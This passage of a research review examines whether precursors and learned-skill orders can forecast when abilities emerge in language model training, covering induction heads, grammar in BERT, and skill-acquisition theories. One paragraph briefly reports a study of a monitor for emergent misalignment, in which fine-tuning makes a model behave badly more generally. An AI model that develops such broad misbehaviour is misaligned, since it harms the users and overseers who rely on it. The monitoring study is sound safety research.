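Howe also tested an alarm based on training loss, choosing the best threshold with hindsight. Its correlation was again 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps late. The loss was falling because the network was already learning to copy, so the alarm detected a jump in progress. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a signal is useful as a warning.

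Howe used the first 15 seeds to set the width of the predicted range and tested it on the other 15. The ranges were typically 300 steps wide and contained all 15 emergence times. Without the precursor, a forecaster who had seen the other runs would need a range of about 1,750 steps.

The precursor probably works so well here because the seeds differed mainly in when the previous-token head formed. After that, every network had the same parts left to learn, from the same data and at the same learning rate, so the rest took a similar amount of time. When one component depends on another, the lag between them can be predictable.

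### Runs in which the ability could not form

If every run eventually learns induction, even a rule unrelated to the circuit can't raise a false alarm. Howe therefore trained 15 *blocked* runs in which induction could not develop. Ten networks trained on the same language without repetition, and the other five had only one layer. The rule raised no alarm in any of the 15 runs.

This test was easier than Howe had intended. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form without repetition and cause false alarms, but it never formed. Each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so a network could predict the next token from the current one and gained nothing by looking one token further back.

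Howe then built a "trap" language in which looking one token further back did help predict the next one, so the previous-token head was useful whether or not a network could learn induction. In all ten runs where induction was blocked, the precursor still appeared and falsely signalled that induction would follow.

A stricter rule raised an alarm only if the previous-token head was strong and the network was already slightly better at copying in the same test. This rule gave no false alarms in the blocked runs of either language. In ten trap-language runs that did learn induction, the alarms came in the same order as induction emerged, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early improvement in copying was also unreliable alone, giving brief false alarms in two of these ten runs.

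The same problem can arise without anyone deliberately setting it up. In the networks that Gibson and colleagues studied, attention to the previous token supported two methods. A network could use induction to predict unfamiliar sequences, or it could recognize which training pattern it was seeing and recall what came next. Which method it learned depended on how many patterns the training data contained. Near the threshold of about 94 patterns, some of the 64 seeds soon formed an induction head, while others had none after 50,000 steps. A forecaster who saw only the previous-token attention couldn't tell which method was developing.

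### From a fixed delay to a proportional one

Howe tested whether the rules worked outside the original setup by publicly committing to each one before training new networks under different conditions. The first two tests used the fixed delay of 825 to 1,125 steps. The third used a later rule in which the delay grows with training time.

| What changed | Rule | Emergence within the predicted range | False alarms |
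|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | Fixed delay | 10 of 10 | None |
| New artificial language | Fixed delay | 9 of 10 | None |
| New learning rate | Proportional delay | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe had expected the fixed delay to be the weakest part of the rule, and a separate experiment broke it. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. But when Howe compared 80 runs across both types of language and all the settings, the alarm usually came at about 84% of the time to emergence. This gives a simple rule:

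emergence time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time

A lower learning rate would plausibly delay the alarm and the ability by the same factor, because it slows every part of training. That explains why the ratio could stay the same when the learning rate changes, but not why it should be 1.19 or similar across languages. Howe suggests that different things the network could learn compete for the same training updates, but hasn't tested this.

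The proportional rule works in more conditions but is much less precise. The range for the blind test ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. For an alarm at step 5,500, that gives steps 6,105 to 7,480, a range of 1,375 steps, which is nearly as wide as the 1,750-step spread among the original 30 networks. Getting the narrower 300-step range requires first training several networks with the same settings.

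Howe's 466 training runs on grokking show how a warning rule can fail when training changes. On handwritten digits, the best rule that avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning under the original conditions, but none under interventions that changed the size of the weights. The rule had used weight size to avoid false alarms, and the interventions changed what weight size indicated. A rule based on Howe's prior knowledge of the mechanism still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the same kind of change. Another signal, which could be computed without the right answers, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but failed a later test because it had mostly been detecting the interventions.

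### Larger models and less familiar abilities

Public checkpoints suggest that the previous-token head also comes first in larger models. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, Howe found it partly formed at 1.07 billion tokens, when induction was almost absent. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, induction was strong. OLMo and OLMo-2 showed the same order. Xu dates previous-token heads later than induction in OLMo, but counts them as having emerged only once there are 30, and the circuit may need only one.

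These checkpoints are too far apart to test how well the lag can be predicted. In Pythia, the ability appears between steps 512 and 1,000, with no checkpoint saved in between, and a lag of 16% would be at most about 160 steps. Howe also argues that public models offer only one run per configuration. *PolyPythias* (2025) now provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes, but a forecast would still require more frequent checkpoints.

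Many internal signals give no advance warning. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) used closely spaced Pythia checkpoints to track a pattern in the weights of the previous-token head, and found that the pattern appeared at the same time as the head's behavior. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more generally. In the 24 runs where both the problem and an alarm occurred, the alarm came before the problem in four, after it in four and at the same time in 16.

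Xu found that the outputs of future induction heads became more varied before or at the checkpoint where the heads became strong. The outputs of future sinks also became more varied, so this change can be an early sign that a head is specializing, but it doesn't reveal what the head will do.

For most abilities that could be dangerous, nobody has identified a precursor comparable to the previous-token head. Howe's controlled forecasts cover only induction, in two-layer networks small enough to train on one consumer graphics card. A company that trains one very large model has no runs with other seeds for measuring the lag and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Howe recommends that companies make blocked runs by removing from the training data whatever the ability depends on, and that in some of these runs the precursor still be useful for another reason.

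## Grammar in masked language models: structure first, then abilities

The induction circuit mainly supports one narrow ability, copying from earlier text. Grammar is a better place to look for a single internal change that leads to many related abilities. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found that a language model's attention began to follow sentence structure over a short stretch of training, and that its scores on many grammatical tests jumped soon afterward. They then repeated the training while suppressing or encouraging this kind of attention.

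### Reading attention as a parse

The model was BERT, a *masked language model* that Google first released in 2018. Training hides, or masks, 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

Linguists often describe a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "The bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "builds". The full set of links in a sentence is its *dependency parse*. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in one type of link, such as the one between a verb and its object. *Syntactic attention* here means this tendency of heads to follow grammatical links. To measure it, Chen and colleagues picked the best head for each type of link. They treated the word with the strongest attention to or from a given word as the head's prediction of what that word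 depends on, then counted how many predictions matched a standard parse.

### The BLiMP test

To test grammar itself, they used a benchmark that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BLiMP*. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is correct, as with "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. (For BERT, Chen and colleagues masked each word in turn and added up the log probabilities.)

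Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates, which makes the pairs well matched but sometimes odd. Individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, so a model that scores in the high eighties does about as well as a person.

### Two jumps in sequence

BERT's loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then leveled off. Average BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply only after that, as the loss kept falling. Accuracy was 74% at step 100,000, after about 13 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues call the rise in syntactic attention the *structure onset* and the rise in accuracy the *capabilities onset*, and date each to the point where its curve accelerates most. The order was the same in all three seeds.

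Replacing both measures with continuous ones did not remove the jumps, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them. Public checkpoints from five other BERT runs are consistent with the same sequence, but they were saved too far apart in training to show which change came first.

An average score can jump even if only a few phenomena improve, so the separate scores matter. Chen and colleagues report that most BLiMP tasks clearly improved at the capabilities onset. Some got worse at the structure onset, which the average doesn't show. This is fairly good evidence of coupled emergence for most of the tasks, but not for all of grammar. It doesn't rule out short lags between tasks, because Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints less often at this stage of training. They warn that this may have made another set of jumps look simultaneous.

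GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers train a model further on each task before testing it. Performance on most GLUE tasks jumped at the structure onset, before the jump in grammar. The same internal change may therefore have helped with different abilities at different times.

### Suppressing and encouraging syntactic attention

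Chen and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimizes to

loss = prediction loss + *λ* × (attention between grammatically linked words)

where the second term adds up, over all linked pairs in the text, the strongest attention that any head pays between the two words. A positive *λ* penalizes syntactic attention and a negative *λ* rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds. The loss columns show prediction loss alone, for which lower is better.

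| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 | GLUE, 100,000 | GLUE, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% | 0.74 | 0.75 |

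With syntactic attention suppressed, neither onset clearly occurred. BLiMP accuracy was 7 points lower than normal at step 100,000 and 13 points lower at step 300,000, although the standard errors at the later step were as large as 5 points. The damage seems specific to grammar. At step 300,000, the suppressed models had almost the same prediction loss as normal models at step 100,000 (1.76 against 1.77) and almost the same GLUE score, but their BLiMP accuracy was 12 points lower. If suppression had only slowed training, BLiMP accuracy should have been similar too.

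Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar. That conclusion is a little too strong, since 62% is still above chance, and they acknowledge that the models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

Encouraging syntactic attention didn't clearly improve the models' grammatical ability, and it made them much worse at predicting words. Their grammatical ability began to improve sharply while syntactic attention was still rising. Beyond a certain level, more syntactic attention seems to bring little benefit.

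### Why the intervention is better evidence than the timing

If grammar improves just after syntactic attention appears, the attention may have caused the improvement, or both may result from something else, such as the model learning which words are nouns and which are verbs. Suppressing the attention separates these explanations in a way that more observations of the same sequence wouldn't. If the attention were only a side effect, grammar should have improved without it.

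Comparing finished models would have been misleading here. Across 25 BERT runs that differed only in random seed, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. But every run may already have had as much as grammar requires, so a lack of correlation between finished models doesn't show that a precursor is unimportant during training.

Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty may also have discouraged the model from using nearby words for other purposes. The suppressed models did pay less attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. They add that when they delayed or advanced the structure onset, the capabilities onset still came after it, which a coincidence would not explain. A useful further check would be to penalize attention between words that are equally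 close but not grammatically linked.

As with induction heads, changing a finished model shows only whether it still depends on the heads. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, which predicts the next word. Four of its heads attend from verbs to their subjects. After "The flower by the bed is", the model should predict "blooming", which suits the flower, over "made", which suits the bed. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun. On a scale where 1 means that the model treats the right noun as the subject and 0 the wrong one, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. This drop was not significantly larger than the one caused by redirecting four random heads.

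They suggest that the information may also be stored elsewhere in the network, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints to test the second idea, but it would reconcile their result with Chen and colleagues', since a precursor can be necessary for learning an ability and hardly matter afterward.

### A competing strategy

The suppressed models' loss also dropped sharply, but at around step 6,000, well before the normal structure onset. The models had become better at using distant words to guess a masked one. At first they improved only when they could see a long stretch of text, and later with shorter and shorter stretches. Chen and colleagues call this use of distant words the alternative strategy and argue that it competes with syntactic attention, since it appeared earlier when they suppressed syntactic attention.

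They then suppressed syntactic attention only at the start of training. When they stopped after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower than normal. This advantage was gone by step 300,000. When they continued well past step 6,000, syntactic attention never spiked. Stopping while the model was switching to the alternative strategy produced the lowest scores on every BLiMP task except ellipsis (leaving out words that the context makes clear).

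That last result may not mean that the grammatical abilities share a cause, because these models also had the worst loss and GLUE scores and may just have been worse at everything. The experiments do show that what a model learns first can affect whether the precursor appears at all. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) later adapted the penalty to suppress induction heads.

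### Separate arrival times in newer models

Later work on models that predict the next token gives less support to the idea that grammar improves in one big jump. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained 60-million-parameter models and tested them every 100 steps. The table shows when five BLiMP tests reached a given accuracy, counting only pairs whose key phrase had not appeared word for word in the training text.

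| Example of the error | 80%, median of three seeds | 70%, one seed | 80%, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paula reference Robert" | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| "this sketches" | 700 | 500 | 1,000 |
| "The student perform" | 800 | 700 | 800 |
| "The mushroom gone bad" | 1,000 | 500 | 800 |
| "There is willing to be a cat existing" | 1,100 | 800 | 1,400 |

The slowest test took almost twice as long as the fastest. The order is not very stable. In the same run, "this sketches" ties for first place at a threshold of 70% but comes fourth at 80%. The spread across all of BLiMP is wider than the table shows, since Muckatira and colleagues chose tests with a jump they could measure. They excluded 19 of the 67 tests because the models already did well within 300 steps, and 27 because accuracy never reached 80% in 2,000 steps.

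Attention to the relevant earlier word also increased, but the largest increases were mostly in different heads for different tests. The first and fourth tests in the table had their largest increase in the same head, but the abilities they measure still emerged 400 steps apart. We would expect this pattern from several smaller changes in attention, although Muckatira and colleagues didn't intervene to check.

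Abilities that appear at different times may still come from a common process. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that learning on BLiMP essentially follows a single dimension, so one growing ability might pass the easy tests before the hard ones. In *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024), accuracy on most phenomena hardly improved over the first 100 million training tokens and then rose sharply. But accuracy on some of them fell before it rose, which is harder to explain by steady progress along one dimension.

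As with induction, the mechanism can keep changing after the ability has arrived. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement in ten seeds of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". No seed reached 2% accuracy by step 512, but the median at step 2,000 was 96.9%. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable, while the circuit behind it usually shrank and often moved to different heads. In a larger Pythia model, two heads controlled agreement early in training and a third took over later.

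### Phenomena that hardly improve

Average BLiMP scores in newer models rise early and then flatten. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) found that 254-million-parameter models reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and gained almost nothing over the next 80 billion, while other language skills kept improving. According to *CxMP* (2026), OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters level off at a similar score by about 50 billion tokens but keep getting better at understanding what grammatical constructions mean.

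The flat average includes some phenomena that models have never learned. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports that Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, averages 84% but scores at chance on one test of reflexive pronouns, which uses sentences like "It's herself that Anna blamed".

They suspected that such sentences were too rare in the training text. To test this, they trained a 124-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and replaced 1% of the text with passages containing about 3,000 examples of one construction. Accuracy on the reflexive test rose from 37% to 79%. The same method improved accuracy on eight of the nine tests where the model had scored below chance. For these constructions, the number of examples in the training text strongly affects whether a model learns them at all, and a large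 model can still lack an ability that a small one has.

Renduchintala and Bhatia also say that extra examples of one construction often help with related ones, but the evidence is mixed. Examples of where "ever" can go in sentences with "only" raised the score on a closely related test from 55% to 98%, but examples of an unrelated type of question raised it to 97%. The examples that fixed performance on the first reflexive test left performance on another reflexive test at chance.

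### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss curve

In BERT, the change in grammar coincided with a visible drop in loss, but in Muckatira and colleagues' models the loss fell smoothly while individual phenomena improved at different times. This can happen because the loss is averaged over all tokens. If an ability affects 2% of tokens and suddenly lowers their loss by 1 nat, the average falls by only 0.02 nats, and many such drops at different times add up to a smooth curve.

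Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding these jumps without deciding in advance which abilities to look for. They follow the loss on each example separately, then divide every change in it among different directions in which the network's weights moved. For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the contribution is roughly

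(slope of the loss on *x* along *b*) × (distance the weights moved along *b*)

plus a correction for curvature. They then group examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that these examples depend on the same skill.

They first tried this on a small network learning to add three-digit numbers, where they knew which skills to expect. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% when they divided the loss by direction. More than a third of the groups based on divided loss had a jump after the overall loss had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

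In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, many of the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along one direction, the loss fell for phrases that rename the noun before them but rose for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Learning one pattern may therefore have briefly made the other harder.

These results make it plausible that training that looks smooth contains many small jumps at different times. They don't yet show that whole abilities arrive that way, because a sudden gain along one direction can be offset by changes along others. Kangaslahti and colleagues also grouped parts of the loss instead of testing whether the model had gained a new ability, and they chose the final grammatical labels by hand after looking at the groups. They have used the method only on small models because it needs frequent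 checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and a lot of computation.

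## The order in which language models acquire 91 simple skills

Two theories from 2023 explain the smooth fall in a language model's loss differently. In one, the model learns separate skills one after another, and these many jumps add up to a smooth curve. In the other, most skills, and combinations of them, improve more or less together as loss falls. Liu and colleagues later measured when public language models learned each of 91 simple tasks and found a similar order in all of the models.

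### Separate skills, learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a model knows comes in indivisible pieces, which they call *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and that models learn the most useful ones first. They also assume that the share of predictions that use the *k*-th quantum falls as a power of its rank:

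*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(α+1)

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a model that has learned the first *n* quanta has an avoidable loss proportional to *n*^−α, which is the smooth power law that researchers observe. If a quantum that applies half as often in text takes twice as long to learn, the model learns the *k*-th quantum at a training step proportional to *k*^(α+1).

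The table works this out for α = 0.4, with the first skill arriving at step 100.

| Rank of skill | Share of predictions that use it | Step learned | Steps until the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 100 | 160 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2,500 | 360 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 63,000 | 890 |

The hundredth skill affects only about one prediction in 2,000, so learning it would not visibly change the average loss. The number of steps between one skill and the next grows, but it shrinks as a share of the training done so far, from 14% after the tenth skill to 1.4% after the hundredth.

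In this theory, models learn two skills together if both are equally common in the training text, whether or not the skills are related. Closely related skills can emerge far apart if one is rare. The gap between them should also be predictable. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a capability will emerge by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text.

They tested the idea first on artificial data that fits their assumptions. The data had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each, a network had to classify the number of 1s among three particular bits as odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the total loss fell smoothly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. This is compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that networks learned similar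 three-bit rules in a random order, because those networks were trained on all their rules equally often.

The evidence from real language is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this by supposing that most tokens need several quanta, but they admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights the smallest Pythia model would need to change to predict each one better. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at an exponent of about −1.24. Their theory implies −1.08, but the measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2. Smooth loss curves don't settle whether learning is discrete either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026)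 notes in its survey of earlier work that other explanations of the same curves start from the statistics of the data.

The claim that common skills come first has better support. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two new tasks, a comparison and modular addition, both written in arbitrary tokens. Each task had several versions, which ranged in frequency from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. The models learned the versions in order of frequency, and only the larger models learned the rare ones.

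The spacing of examples also mattered. When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models did worse on the task, although they saw the same number of examples. The researchers think training on other text overwrites what a model has just learned about a rare task, and that large models retain more of it than small ones, which have to relearn the task almost from scratch. So two skills that are equally common in the training text might still emerge at different times if examples of one come in clusters.

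*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. In the Domino model, the hundredth skill is learned after ten times as many steps as the tenth, rather than the 25 times shown in the table. Skills are learned one by one in both models, so knowing their order would not tell a forecaster which schedule applies.

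### Skills and combinations that improve together

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) tries to explain why many skills seem to appear at roughly the same scale, and why models can combine them in ways they have probably never seen. It assumes that each piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills. For example, to understand a sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the word "because" and know something about demonstrations. A model's *competence* at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that need both.

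They then assume that the model's mistakes on such questions decrease along with its *excess loss*, the part of the loss that a perfect model could avoid. Since each text mixes skills at random, a small set of mistakes can't seriously impair most skills at once. As the loss falls, the model must therefore become more competent at most skills, though the theory doesn't predict which ones.

The same argument applies to combinations. If the model's excess loss falls by a factor of *m*, the theory guarantees at least the performance on groups of *m* skills that it previously guaranteed on single skills. By the scaling laws that Arora and Goyal use, making both the model and its training data ten times larger cuts excess loss roughly in half. Suppose that a model starts out making mistakes on 20% of texts:

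| Scale | Texts with a mistake | Same guarantee now covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | Single skills |
| 10× | 10% | Pairs |
| 100× | 5% | Groups of four |
| 1,000× | 2.5% | Groups of eight |

With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 10³² ways to choose eight in order. That is far more than the number of tokens in any training set, so the model can't have been trained on most of them.

Arora and Goyal say that combinations of skills emerge at "very similar scaling" to the skills themselves. But their result allows a lag, because the guarantee for pairs requires ten times the scale of the guarantee for single skills. That lag is short compared with the enormous number of combinations, but long for anyone trying to predict when a model will be able to do something. It is also an upper limit, and combinations could emerge sooner, because the theory gives only a minimum for performance.

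The skills improve together partly because of how Arora and Goyal define competence. A mistake on a text counts against every skill the text needs, even if only one caused it. A skill the model has mastered can therefore score low because it often appears alongside skills the model lacks, and its score will rise when those improve. Arora and Goyal chose this rule to avoid defining what a skill is, and they note that it understates true competence.

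In both theories, common skills come early, but the theories differ on combinations of skills. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, so if "put this word in its *-ing* form and in capitals" is a quantum of its own, a model could learn it before either part. They acknowledge that a hierarchy in which some quanta depend on others might be more realistic. Arora and Goyal treat a combination as made of its parts, and their theory guarantees competence at the combination later than at the parts, by a limited factor. Neither theory predicts which tasks a real model will learn first.

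### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Liu and colleagues proposed that skills emerge in a stable order across models and that combined skills emerge after their component skills. They call this the *implicit curriculum hypothesis*, because nobody arranges the training text from easy to hard.

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks on topics such as spelling, word forms, translation, arithmetic, logic and reading comprehension. Another 38 *composite* tasks chain simple operations together, such as translating "hello" into French, then putting the result in capitals. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. The models come from four families, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia, and have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The two LLM360 models are the same size, but one was trained on a lot of code and the other mostly on ordinary language.

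The main comparison uses a fixed threshold of 80% accuracy. The table gives the broad order, with an example of each kind of task.

| Order | Kind of task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| | Simple pronouns | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who is "she"? | Alice |
| | Changing case | b | B |
| | Word forms | child | children |
| | Translation | hello | bonjour |
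| Latest | Multi-step arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |

One would expect copying to come first, since induction heads form early and can copy arbitrary tokens. Many of the composite tasks are among the last that models learn. Part of this order may come from the all-or-nothing scoring, which penalizes long answers.

To compare models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and calculated the *rank correlation* for each pair of models. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. As a rough guide, if the data follow a bell curve and there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that about four in five pairs of tasks emerge in the same order in both models. At 0.64, slightly under three in four do.

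Size seems to affect the order at least as much as family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model agrees more closely with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model (0.92), which had different training data, than with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (0.72). The two LLM360 models agree at 0.87 despite their different data. If the order depends on how often text uses each skill, this suggests that the skills' relative frequencies are similar in the two datasets, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure them.

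### How much of the agreement is about timing

The correlations include tasks that a model never learned, which Liu and colleagues ranked as tied for last. These ties can produce a high correlation even if the order of the other tasks is random. If two models fail the same third of the tasks and learn the rest in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still about 0.69. If they fail the same fifth instead, it is 0.48.

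Models often fail the same tasks in this set. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve spelling a word backwards, and Liu and colleagues mention that models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. These shared failures show which tasks are too hard for the models, but they are less useful for predicting which of two learnable tasks will come first. They may also help explain why models of similar size agree so well, since those models probably fail many of the same tasks.

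Changing the definition of emergence has a large effect. Liu and colleagues also tried a *relative* threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a given fraction of its own best score on the task. This table covers 36 pairs of models.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
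| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Agreement is about as good with a fixed threshold of 50% as with one of 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one fixed threshold. With relative thresholds, agreement drops substantially, and for some pairs it almost disappears. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models, which can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. A model whose best score is 10% counts as acquiring the task at 8%, perhaps very early, while a model whose best is 90% has to reach 72%. This explanation is reasonable, and a fixed threshold is better for measuring when a model becomes able to do a task.

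But a relative threshold also breaks up the group of tasks tied for last place, because a model with any success on a task now gets an acquisition date for it. Some of the lost agreement may therefore have come from tasks that both models failed to learn. Recalculating the correlations using only tasks that both models eventually learned would test this.

Small tests add some noise. Each of the three basic logic tasks has only 12 true-or-false questions, so a model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 10 right and passing an 80% threshold. Over 20 checkpoints, if the guesses are independent, it has about a one in three chance of passing at least once. Requiring three passes in a row almost eliminates this problem, and the average correlation under that rule is 0.79, so lucky scores are not responsible for the shared order.

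### Composite tasks and their parts

Liu and colleagues report that composite skills emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases (71%). In 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, the composite emerged before one of its parts. In the other three, which they call strong inversions, it emerged before both. They don't explain how 38 composites give 76 cases.

The 54 cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. Ties count as the expected order, and under the rule for unlearned tasks, a part and its composite are tied if the model learned neither. Exact-match scoring also tends to delay tasks with more steps. If errors are independent, a model must do each part correctly about 89% of the time to reach 80% on a two-step composite. The composite would therefore usually come later even if learning the parts did not help the model learn to combine them.

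Some of the inversions may come from the design of the tasks. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. In the simple version of that task, the input is a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", and the correct answer is "t". In the composite versions, the input is usually a single word, which may be easier.

Other composites have shortcuts. One is to give the last letter of a word spelled backwards, which is the word's first letter, so a model can get it right without being able to reverse words. Another is to give the first letter of a word's Spanish translation, which is sometimes also the first letter of the English word, as with "hello" and "hola". Common combinations may also be easy to learn directly, since "RUNNING" in capitals probably appears many times in a model's training data. Liu and colleagues cite research by Khandelwal and Pavlick in which language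 models sometimes worked through the intermediate step of a composite task and sometimes went straight to the answer.

These problems show how hard it is to know in advance what a task requires, not that models learn combinations without their parts. The same difficulty complicated Piaget's claim that children need classification before number. A better test would change the training data. Liu and colleagues mention Skill-It, a 2023 method that treats skill B as dependent on skill A if training on A reduces the amount of data needed to learn B. To apply that standard here, one could remove examples of capital letters from the training text, or add more, and see whether the model learned to produce "RUNNING" later or sooner.

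### Predicting the learning curve of an unseen task

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that look similar inside a model have similar learning curves. They prompted a model with several examples of a task and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. They averaged this activity over the prompts it answered correctly to get one list of numbers, or *vector*, for each task. In most models, the vector came from the whole internal state at one layer.

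They then held out one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve from the others. The similarity between two tasks with vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ is

exp(−‖*v*₁ − *v*₂‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. The predicted accuracy at each training step is a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracy at that step, with weights calculated from these similarities.

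For 26 composites in nine models, the squared correlation (*R*²) between the predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The typical error in accuracy was 7 to 20 percentage points. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the prediction for translating French into English capitals had an *R*² of 0.99 and an error of 1.7 points. For translating English into French capitals, the *R*² was only 0.51.

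When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the error rose in every model, by 13.5 points on average and from 6.8 to 20.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Yet *R*² hardly changed in some models, and in the largest it rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. *R*² can be high when a predicted curve has the right shape but is too high or too low throughout. A curve that is 20 points too high could cross an 80% threshold long before the real one does, so the error matters more for dating a capability.

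Near-duplicate tasks probably account for some of the method's success with the full set. When the method predicts the task of translating French into upper-case English, the other tasks include translating French into lower-case English. A model that has just learned one is likely to learn the other soon. This would be an example of closely matched tasks emerging together, like the equal and unequal versions of the water task.

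The method fills in a task's missing training curve but doesn't forecast future scores. It needs the other tasks' scores at the same training step. It also needs a model that can already do the held-out task, because the vector comes only from correct answers. A developer could use it to reconstruct when an ability probably appeared in an earlier run. To get a warning during a run, the developer would need the vector from another source, perhaps an older model, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

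### What a shared order leaves open

A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between tasks. If one model learns three tasks after 20, 40 and 60 billion tokens and another learns them after 20, 400 and 900 billion, the rank correlation is 1, but predicting the second model's gaps from the first's would give badly wrong answers. Liu and colleagues say that the absolute times vary across models, but they don't test whether the gaps do too. They suggest using the tasks to check whether a training run is ahead of or behind schedule, which would require knowing the gaps as well as the order.

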